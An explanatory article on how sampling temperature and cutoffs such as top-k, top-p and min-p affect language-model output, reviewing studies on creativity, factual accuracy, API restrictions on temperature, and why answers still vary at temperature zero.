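Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. If *k* is 50, the good token in the last column of the table is left with 49 bad ones instead of 1,000. Its chance of being chosen rises from 9 to 66 percent at a temperature of 2, and from 30 to 90 percent at 1.5. The weakness of top-k is that *k* stays the same whether one token makes sense at that point or 200 do.

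Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The set is small when the model gives one token most of the probability and large when it spreads the probability widely. At high temperatures, how well this works depends on whether the program makes the cut before or after it applies the temperature. With *p* at 0.9, making the cut first removes every bad token, because the good token alone reaches 90 percent. If the program applies a temperature of 2 first, the good token has only 9 percent, so the program has to keep 891 bad tokens to reach 90 percent, and the good token's chance barely improves.

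Min-p sampling was designed to fix this problem. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) bases the cutoff on the probability of the most likely token. The program multiplies that probability by a base value, usually 0.05 or 0.1, and removes every token below the result. In the example with 1,000 bad tokens, the top token has a probability of 8.7 percent at a temperature of 2, so a base value of 0.05 puts the cutoff at about 0.43 percent. Each bad token has a probability of only 0.09 percent, so the program removes them all. They all return at once when the temperature passes about 3.

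Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an unfinished sentence about rainbows, "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At a temperature of 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent as the next word. At 3, this falls to 34.4 percent, and words such as "water" and "moisture" become real possibilities. At that higher temperature, top-p raises "light" only to 38.2 percent, while min-p raises it to 80.9 percent and gives the rest to "sunlight", which also fits. In a story about a sword fight, where many words could come next, min-p keeps a wide range of them. The word "was" has a probability of 70.3 percent at a temperature of 1 and 18.5 percent at 3 with min-p.

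All three methods treat likely tokens as good and unlikely ones as bad, so they don't help when a model ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra". They can make the error more likely. With *p* at 0.5, top-p removes "Canberra".

### Who can change these settings?

Most people who use chatbots can't change these settings. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT generally have no temperature control. Typing "use a temperature of zero" into the chat only adds those words to the model's input, and the software that draws the tokens keeps the setting its developers chose.

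Developers who build their own products usually reach a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. Temperature has long been a standard API option. For OpenAI's models it can range from 0 to 2, according to *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026). That study left top-p at its default because OpenAI's documentation recommends changing only one of the two settings. Changing both makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference.

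Many newer models, especially reasoning models, no longer let developers set the temperature. GPT-5 rejected a temperature of 0.2 and allowed only the default of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. For GPT-5.4, developers can set the temperature only if they turn reasoning off. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) had to leave the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 out of a comparison of temperatures for the same reason.

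Anthropic, which makes Claude, removed the settings in stages. Its 2025 guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set either temperature or top-p, because a request with both would fail. The blog AI Beat (2026) reported in April that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any value other than the default for temperature, top-p or top-k. The blog quotes a migration guide that told developers to leave the settings out and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior."

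Later Claude models continued this policy. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can fail if it includes any of the three settings. The change can be harder to notice on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the settings "will be ignored", so an old program may keep setting the temperature to zero with no effect.

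Some models still accept these settings. Anthropic says in its November 2026 release notes that text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-generated, if the request used a non-default temperature. Deng and colleagues set a temperature for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. People who run an open model on their own computers can choose any value.

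GPT-5's temperature is fixed at 1 rather than 0, so the program still draws tokens at random, and the same question can get different answers.

### Does a higher temperature make writing more creative?

Researchers usually require a creative story to be good or useful in some way as well as new, because random letters can be new too. Temperature clearly affects randomness, but it is harder to establish whether it affects creativity.

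In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from 2023, to "Write a story" at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. They compared these stories with the one the model wrote under greedy decoding. Thirty-six people each rated five of the 31 stories on five-point scales. They judged how new and how typical a story was compared with the greedy one, how well its sentences held together, and how hard it was to follow.

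Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the stories' novelty by about 0.6 points, or about 0.3 per point of temperature, but made them about 0.5 points harder to follow. The researchers found no significant effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences held together. They concluded that temperature has a much weaker influence than the name "creativity parameter" suggests.

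They also had the model write 100 stories at each temperature and used a computer to compare their wording and meaning with those of the greedy story. The stories written at high temperatures covered much the same range as those written at lower ones. A higher temperature made a small batch more likely to include an unusual story, but it did not seem to enable the model to write a different kind of story.

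The study used one model and one very short prompt, and the raters agreed only modestly about novelty. It also limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k sampling), because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly at high temperatures. So the small loss of coherence it found at a temperature of 2 doesn't apply to a program that draws from the whole vocabulary.

Nguyen and colleagues argued that min-p makes high temperatures useful for creative work. In their main test with people, Llama 3 70B wrote stories at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and 54 participants rated sets of three stories on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers reported that min-p scored higher than top-p on both quality and diversity. ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation.

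In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for ordinary sampling with no cutoff, a third of the scores collected. It had also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including a setting where top-p kept only the top 10 percent of the probability, which naturally produced very similar stories. Nguyen and colleagues themselves later called those low-diversity settings "quite experimental".

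Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 comparisons, using the settings meant to give more diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. That comparison was with ordinary sampling, on quality at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more participants preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with people and said it supported their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p did better only at settings where the stories scored worse overall than at other settings. They also tested the samplers on school mathematics problems, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Min-p did about as well as the others when the researchers tried the same number of settings for each sampler to find its best ones.

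The critique convincingly challenges the claim that min-p is better in general. But as the arithmetic shows, min-p still removes unlikely tokens that top-p can let through at high temperatures, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit there. However, the original study gives writers little reason to choose such a high temperature. With min-p at its more diverse setting, participants rated the stories about equally diverse at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 (7.74, 7.96 and 7.66), while their quality ratings fell from 8.02 at a temperature of 1 to 7.57 at 3.

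In more recent experiments, very high temperatures also spoiled creative writing when the model was free to choose very unlikely words. Parupudi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank sets of three responses, written at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, by creativity, marking down incoherent text. GPT-4o ranked the response written at 1.5 last for 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini did so for all 500. The two lower temperatures were close, with GPT-4o putting 0.8 first 293 times and 0.3 first 217 times, counting ties. Three of the researchers ranked 150 sets without knowing the temperatures and found almost no difference between 0.3 and 0.8.

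Below the point where text falls apart, the results depend on the model and on what the researchers measure:

- *CreativityPrism* (2025) found that temperature had little influence on scores for short stories by two open models, though their scores on a separate creativity index rose slightly.
- *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) set both temperature and top-p to their maximum for four models. Two scored higher for creativity and two scored lower.
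- In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), temperature had no visible relationship with convergent creativity, a term that in psychology refers to finding an answer that fits the task.
- *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) used a word-association test and found signs of a stricter trade-off between novelty and appropriateness at higher temperatures. At the high setting, 68 of GPT-4's 539 answers were invalid.

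The best evidence for the "creativity" label comes from measures of variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's answers became more diverse as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2. But having the model reason in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* found more precision and less creative exploration at 0.4 than at 1. However, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) found that on one set of common-sense questions, temperatures above 0.5 added almost no variety in wording and made the answers less accurate.

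Post-training may explain why temperature often does so little. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from several versions of OLMo, an open model, at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and four values of top-p. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the version whose post-training stopped after the first step, in which the model learns from chosen examples. As the temperature rose, the score for similarity among that version's stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9. The paper connects this with earlier findings that post-training distorts a model's probabilities so much that changing the temperature no longer works well.

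The formula shows how that could happen. If post-training has raised one token's probability to 99.9 percent and left 0.1 percent to a single alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the alternative's probability only to about 1 percent. At the much higher temperature needed to make the alternative common, the thousands of bad tokens at other points in the text would become common too.

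### Asking for creativity in the prompt

A user who can't change the temperature can still ask for a poem, an unusual idea or a wilder ending. The request becomes part of the text from which the model computes its scores, so it changes those scores and can change which token comes first. Temperature only widens or narrows the gaps between scores the model has already computed. A chatbot asked for a story about a dragon will write about a dragon even at a temperature of zero.

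The difference matters for accuracy because a request for creativity can make invention appropriate, as in fiction. But if a user asks a chatbot to make a real person's biography more vivid, the request doesn't make clear whether the chatbot may invent details. A low temperature won't prevent it from inventing them, because the most likely continuation of a vivid biography may well include a colorful scene that never happened.

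Changing the prompt can also increase variety much more than raising the temperature does. Deng and colleagues collected 990 ideas for fitness products from 99 people, and another 990 from 99 separate GPT-4o sessions under each condition. They sorted each idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, which gave 810 possible combinations. The human ideas covered 209 of these, while GPT-4o's covered 89 at a temperature of 1 and 97 at 1.5. At 2, the model's output was garbled too often to sort reliably.

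They then left the temperature at 1 and changed the prompt. In one condition, each session began by assigning the model the role of a different ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. The number of combinations rose to 208, about the same as for the human participants. With famous creative people as the roles, it was only 164. The researchers suggest that such people often appear together in the training text, so their names lead the model to similar ideas.

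In another condition, the model also had to write short titles first, revise them to be more varied, and then expand them into full ideas. Combined with the ordinary roles, this raised the number to 264, well above the human figure, though these counts measure the variety of the ideas, not their quality. The same prompts raised the number from 63 to 274 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 68 to 263 for gpt-5.6-sol, which has no temperature setting to change.

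## Does raising the temperature make answers less accurate?

Renze and Guven observed in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) that the usual advice to set a low temperature for factual work rarely comes with evidence. Several groups have since tested models at different temperatures, and their conclusions range from no significant effect to a collapse in accuracy.

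### Between 0 and 1

Renze and Guven built an exam from ten sets of multiple-choice problems in subjects such as science, mathematics, medicine and law. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, on a 100-question version at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with each model answering every question ten times at each temperature. They also tested GPT-3.5, one of the nine, on a 1,000-question version.

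Temperature made no statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. On the longer exam, the p-value was 0.403, which means that chance alone would produce at least as much variation about 40 percent of the time. On the shorter exam, eight of the nine models had p-values of 0.689 or more. The ninth, Llama 2 7B, had a p-value of 0.072, but it did no better than guessing and put 39 percent of its answers in the wrong format. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed stable as the temperature changed with all five prompts the researchers tried.

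These results are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Most of the models did slightly worse as the temperature rose, and the statistical test could easily miss a gradual decline because it treats the 11 temperatures as unordered groups and doesn't account for the models answering the same questions at each temperature.

A stable average can also hide large changes on single questions. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none, while at higher temperatures its results were more mixed. Suppose it goes from ten right answers to seven on one question, and from none to three on another. Its average is 50 percent both times, but anyone who asks only the first question now has a 30 percent chance of a wrong answer. (On two of the ten problem sets, one from the American law school admission test and one from SAT mathematics,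 this kind of shift produced a significant test result even though the average stayed about the same.)

The models in that experiment are now old, but a test with much newer ones had the same result. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. An answer counted as complete recall if it gave both versions and nothing wrong. It counted as failed recall if it gave neither version or included a wrong one. The researchers ran four open models at temperatures of 0 and 1, with all other settings unchanged.

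| Model | Complete recall at 0 | Complete recall at 1 | Failed recall at 0 | Failed recall at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

The largest difference in complete recall was 0.46 points, or about five questions. Failed recall is the closest of these measures to a rate of false answers, but it also includes replies of "I don't know", which the models were prompted to give rather than guess. Failed recall was slightly lower at temperature zero for three of the models and slightly higher for Gemma. Pan and colleagues compared each model's results question by question at the two temperatures, which makes their test more sensitive than the one from 2024, but they still found no significant change in complete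 recall.

Temperature also has little effect on most models when they answer from a document. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each with about 7 billion weights, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The models answered two sets of medical questions, and each question came with a text that contained the answer. The researchers broke each model's answer into simple statements and scored from 0 to 1 how closely these matched the statements in a reference answer. For Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, the score at a temperature of 1 was within 0.02 of the score at 0 on both sets.

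Falcon-7B was different. Its score fell from 0.604 to 0.466 on consumer health questions and from 0.454 to 0.385 on questions about biomedical research. Its answers to the health questions also became less similar to the text it had received (0.646 to 0.520), which suggests they were less faithful to it. The paper describes the other three models as instruction-tuned, meaning post-training had taught them to follow requests, and includes Falcon as a baseline. This difference in training may explain the gap, since temperature often has less effect after post-training. The scores measure similarity, not the share of correct answers, so part of Falcon's drop could come from changes in wording.

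*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) compared how temperature and instructions affect the accuracy of three small open models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Instructions had a significant effect on accuracy, and temperature had a comparatively minor one. Showing the models a few example answers gave the best average score, but it was only 0.189 on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap with a reference answer. A true answer in different words scores badly on this scale, so the score is a poor measure of how often the models were right. Still, one would expect temperature to have a minor effect if the models had learned many of these misconceptions, like the model that ranked "Sydney" first.

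### When the model starts out right

The clearest harm below a temperature of 1 comes from a pilot study of medical diagnosis. Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, wrote up four emergency cases and gave each to GPT-4o 250 times at each of five temperatures. The model had to list three possible diagnoses with the most likely one first. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure without the findings of the physical examination. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis came first. (The averages without the examination are calculated from the paper's results for each case.)

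| Temperature | Cholangitis, with examination | Average of four cases, with examination | Myxedema coma, without examination | Average of four cases, without examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 98.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% |
| 0.75 | 81.6% | 93.6% | 3.6% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 89.4% | 9.2% | 48% |

When given the examination findings, GPT-4o was always right at temperature zero and right 89.4 percent of the time at 1. Most of the drop in accuracy came from cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. The model always diagnosed carbon monoxide poisoning correctly at every temperature. Over the 250 repetitions, it proposed an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per case at zero and about 26 at 1.

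After the researchers removed the examination findings, raising the temperature helped in one case. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o always listed myxedema coma, a dangerous lack of thyroid hormone, but never ranked it first. At 1, it ranked it first 9.2 percent of the time. The same change lowered its accuracy on a case of meningitis from 100 to 82.8 percent, so average accuracy hardly changed. Cholangitis never appeared on the list at any temperature. The removed findings included jaundice and a tender abdomen, the signs that point to it.

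The many repetitions make these percentages fairly precise for the four cases, but four cases are far too few to represent emergency medicine. The study also tested only one model.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, used many more questions and reached a bleaker conclusion. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models on three sets of factual questions, without access to documents. For each model and set, they found 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, cutting off the answers after five tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, for every model on every set. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o-mini and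 Qwen-2.5-14B held up better.

The researchers kept only questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100 percent and could only fall. They excluded any question a model got wrong at 0, even if it would have gotten it right at 1. This design works well for its purpose, which was to test how stable a model's correct answers are, but it can't show whether a higher temperature makes the model less accurate overall.

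The overall effect depends on gains as well as losses. Let *a* be the share of questions a model gets right at zero. Let *l* be the share of those right answers that it loses at a higher temperature, and *g* the share of its wrong answers that become right. Then:

accuracy at the higher temperature = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

The diagnosis results show how much the change in accuracy depends on *a*. With the examination findings, *a* was 100 percent, so the model had no wrong answers to correct. It lost 10.6 percent of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by 10.6 points. Without the findings, *a* was 50 percent. The model lost a similar share of its right answers, 8.6 percent, but corrected 4.6 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore 0.5 × 0.914 + 0.5 × 0.046, or 48 percent, a fall of only 2 points.

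Fastowski and colleagues set *a* to 100 percent, so they measured only *l*. In the test by Pan and colleagues, complete recall at temperature zero was between 11 and 23 percent, which left much room for gains. This probably explains some of the difference between a steady decline and no visible change. The usual advice therefore makes most sense for easy questions, because a model that already gets nearly everything right can lose accuracy at a higher temperature but can hardly gain any.

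### Above 1

Renze and Guven's finding of no significant effect covered only temperatures from 0 to 1, but Fastowski and colleagues describe it as extending to 1.6 and say the decline in accuracy they found contradicts it. Renze and Guven did test one model, GPT-3.5, up to 1.6. Its accuracy fell quickly above 1 as the text became incoherent, reaching zero at around 1.6. Random guessing on a multiple-choice exam would have scored higher, so GPT-3.5 must have stopped giving usable answers.

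Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerated higher temperatures before their performance broke down. They tested 12 open models from 2023 and 2024 at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9. In a test of how well the models followed instructions, scores barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1. Scores then dropped abruptly between 1 and 1.3 for small models (1 to 4 billion weights) and between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones (6 to 13 billion). Large models (40 to 80 billion) had a milder drop between 1.6 and 1.9.

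The researchers measured five other abilities as well. The table shows how much the score of the worst-affected model in each class varied across the seven temperatures. (Figures above 100 percent are possible, apparently because the paper divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the average score.)

| Ability | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
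| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Summarization | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |

Larger models' performance varied less with temperature on every ability, and for summarization the difference was very large. Translation got worse even in large models, perhaps because only a few wordings count as a good translation. These figures cover the whole temperature range up to 1.9, so they would greatly exaggerate the risk for someone choosing between 0.3 and 0.8.

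On the causal reasoning questions, which had three options each, medium and large models did slightly better at a temperature of 1.3 than at lower temperatures. Small models scored only a little above chance at most temperatures. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models at temperatures up to 4 and found that output was worse and less consistent above 2.

Differences in training can evidently affect the stability of a model's answers more than a moderate difference in size does. Fastowski and colleagues found that the correct answers of Qwen-2.5-3B were more stable on average than those of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Falcon-7B did not stay steady on the medical questions, although the three models that did were about the same size.

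### Short answers and long ones

GPT-3.5 scored zero at 1.6, but the short factual answers that Fastowski and colleagues tested could survive a temperature of 2. Their paper doesn't state this directly, but it follows from the score they use to measure stability. For each fact, they found the breaking temperature *b*, the lowest at which the model was right in fewer than half of its ten attempts. They also recorded the entropy *H* of the answer at zero, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible tokens. *H* runs from 0, where one token has all the probability, to 1, where ten tokens share it equally. In its simplest version, the score is:

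f = (1 − H)(b + 1) − H/(b + 1)

score = (f + 1)/(f + 2)

A fact that breaks can score at most 0.8. This happens when the model is certain of the fact, so *H* is 0, and the fact breaks at a temperature of 2, the top of the range, which makes *f* 3 and the score 4/5. Facts that never broke scored 1. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.923, which is possible only if at least 61 percent of its facts never broke. Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 0.935, so at least 67 percent of its facts never broke. "Collapse" is therefore a fair description of the small Llama models but not of these two, which still got most of the facts they had right at zero correct at least half the time at every temperature up to 2.

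Answer length is a likely reason. In the sweep up to 1.6, GPT-3.5 had to write out its reasoning before choosing an option, whereas the factual answers had at most five tokens. Suppose each token has a 9 percent chance of being bad, as in the earlier example at a temperature of 1.5. A five-token answer would then contain no bad tokens about 62 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a 50-token answer.

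The same reasoning may explain why some kinds of fact were more stable than others. Fastowski and colleagues compared each model's 1,000 most stable answers with its 1,000 least stable. Numbers and places appeared more often among the stable answers, and the names of people and groups were the least stable in every model. The researchers suggest that a year takes fewer tokens than a person's name, so it offers fewer chances for an error.

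There is little good evidence on how temperature affects long factual texts, though they should lose the most accuracy at higher temperatures if length matters so much. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements, then used software to look for additions that the originals didn't support, such as Microsoft's cloud services in a job that had involved only Amazon's. Without safeguards, the average number of hallucinations the software found per résumé fell from 2.48 at a temperature of 0 to 1.80 at 1. With a full set of safeguards, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

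Neither trend is strong evidence. The rise was from three to six hallucinations across all the résumés. The fall came from counts that varied greatly between résumés, and Indukuri and Agrawal are cautious about it. The software also looked mainly for known technologies and changed job titles, so it would have missed an invented sales figure. Still, it is plausible that hallucinations of this kind don't increase with temperature. An advertisement that mentions Microsoft's services makes their names likely next tokens, so the most probable version of the résumé may already be false.

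### Multiple choice, free text and unreadable answers

The type of question affects how many wrong answers a higher temperature can correct. A multiple-choice question has only a few options, so if the model's top answer is wrong, a random draw has a fair chance of picking the right one. A question about a stranger's birthday has 364 wrong answers, so a random draw will rarely fix an error. Newly correct answers should therefore offset newly wrong ones more often in multiple-choice tests than in free text.

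This can't be the main reason for the stable results at temperatures below 1, because Pan and colleagues found almost no change with free-text answers. A simpler explanation is that post-training puts nearly all the probability on one token at the points that decide the answer, so sampling at a temperature of 1 usually picks the top token anyway. These models also reasoned before answering, which may have helped them recover from an odd word. The cholangitis case shows what happens when the probability is less concentrated.

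Accuracy can also fall without a rise in hallucination, because most of these tests give no credit for gibberish or an answer in the wrong format, just as they give none for a fluent falsehood. One of Li and colleagues' extra tests asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing would be right about half the time. At a temperature of 1, the smallest model, with about 1 billion weights, scored 19.6 percent. At the temperature that had worked best for that type of task, it scored 50 percent. A score far below chance on a yes-or-no question suggests that the model often failed to give a clear yes or no. The better temperature seems to have restored its ability to guess, but there is no sign that it knew the answers at either setting.

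Gibberish is unlikely to fool someone using a chatbot. GPT-4o's wrong diagnoses at a temperature of 1 were more dangerous because they were in the required format and could look as plausible as the correct diagnosis.

### What this means for each range

Raising the temperature from 0 to about 0.5 lowers accuracy very little. Even in the diagnosis study, where accuracy started at 100 percent and could only fall, the average dropped by just 1.6 points.

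Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 usually changes average accuracy by no more than a point or two in models that have had post-training, and sometimes accuracy rises slightly. Models such as GPT-5, whose temperature is fixed at 1, fall within this range. The risk of error is concentrated in questions where the model gives the right answer only a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, and users can't easily recognize these questions. A developer whose model already answers nearly all its questions correctly has a good reason to keep the temperature near 0.5.

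Between 1 and about 1.5, raising the temperature makes many small models less accurate, but this is less true of large ones. Long answers are more likely to lose accuracy than short ones, and a cutoff such as min-p may reduce the loss. The experiments that covered this range used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models could well break down at different temperatures.

Temperatures above 1.5 clearly make answers less accurate for most models and most tasks. The exceptions are very short answers to which the model assigns a high probability, and some tasks, such as summarization, in large models with a top-p cutoff. Much of the error at these temperatures is text that no longer makes sense.

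## Does setting the temperature to zero prevent false answers?

At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. This prevents an error only when the most likely answer is true and a random draw would have picked a false one. When the most likely answer is false, the model gives it every time, as the imaginary model that ranked "Sydney" above "Canberra" would.

### The same wrong answer every time

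DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, which suggested that it was guessing. At temperature zero, it would probably have given the same date each time. Someone who repeated the question to check the answer would have found that reassuring, but the date would almost certainly still have been wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent" error as one in which the greedy (temperature-zero) answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. Setting the temperature to zero can't fix such an error, because randomness didn't cause it. Checking whether repeated answers agree won't expose it either.

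Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in four versions, and requested a temperature of zero. Each model answered every version five times. On average, a model changed its final answer less than once over the five attempts, but only 52.5 percent of the answers were correct.

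Half the versions included an irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In the five models with no reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 44.3 to 30.4 percent, but answers became slightly more consistent because the models gave the same wrong answer more often. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy, but their answers became slightly less consistent.

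Answers can also vary without being wrong. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, a 2026 study of AI-written programs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments.

### Why answers can still vary at zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same question every time, but chatbots that run on a company's servers often give different answers. One reason is that the company may not apply the temperature setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent identical requests to seven commercial models, each through two services. Of these 14 combinations, eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four, all Google's, accepted it but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku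 4.5 ran at zero.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google's later documentation for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores custom temperatures, and *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests.

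OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet and seems to ignore it for GPT-5.5 too. Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request with a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter and got a normal answer with no error message. Some of the inconsistency Akimitsu found in reasoning models may therefore come from ordinary random sampling.

The other reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

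A language model's logits come from enormous numbers of such additions. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The number of other people using the service affects the batch size, so it can slightly change the logits for an identical question. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this as the main cause of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed controls only the random draw.

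These tiny differences matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top token when it processed a text alone with its top token when it processed the text in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or about 0.2 percent. In every case, the gap between the top two logits was less than 0.05, so the first token was at most about 5 percent more likely than the second. With a less precise number format, the top token changed at 320 steps, or about 1 percent.

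One changed token can alter the rest of an answer. In the same study, 53.8 percent of answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. The researchers then trained the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, whether or not the top one was correct. This reduced the share of differing answers to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

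Software can also avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same request 1,000 times on a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method slows the model, by 18 percent in Suzuki's test.

Temperature zero still greatly reduces variation where a service applies it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran the same prompt repeatedly on GPT-4o-mini. At temperature zero, the number of different outputs was about 24 percent of the number of runs, compared with 99 percent at 0.7. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the variation left at zero occurs only on the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. If one of those options is true and the other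 false, the batch size can determine which one the user gets.

Suzuki found that such changes can affect the substance of an answer. Suzuki asked models to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a regulatory requirement, sending each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 4 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's. Its wording or verdict changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic and 2 through Amazon.

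Suzuki didn't measure whether the verdicts were right, and points out that a system can reproduce a wrong assessment exactly. (Suzuki works for a company that sells a fully repeatable system for this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that other services vary.)

### A test with documents and missing facts

The largest study of temperature and fabrication is Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig tested 35 open models, with 1 billion to 480 billion weights, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig ran each model eight times at each temperature for every document length and type of hardware used with that model. The study processed about 172 billion tokens.

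Roig filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to turn them into documents. Because the correct answers were known in advance, a program could score the models' answers without human judges or another language model. The models also couldn't have memorized the answers in training, since the facts were invented.

Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required the model to combine facts from several. A third group asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. Any specific answer to a question in this third group was a fabrication, so the fabrication rate is the share of those questions that a model got wrong.

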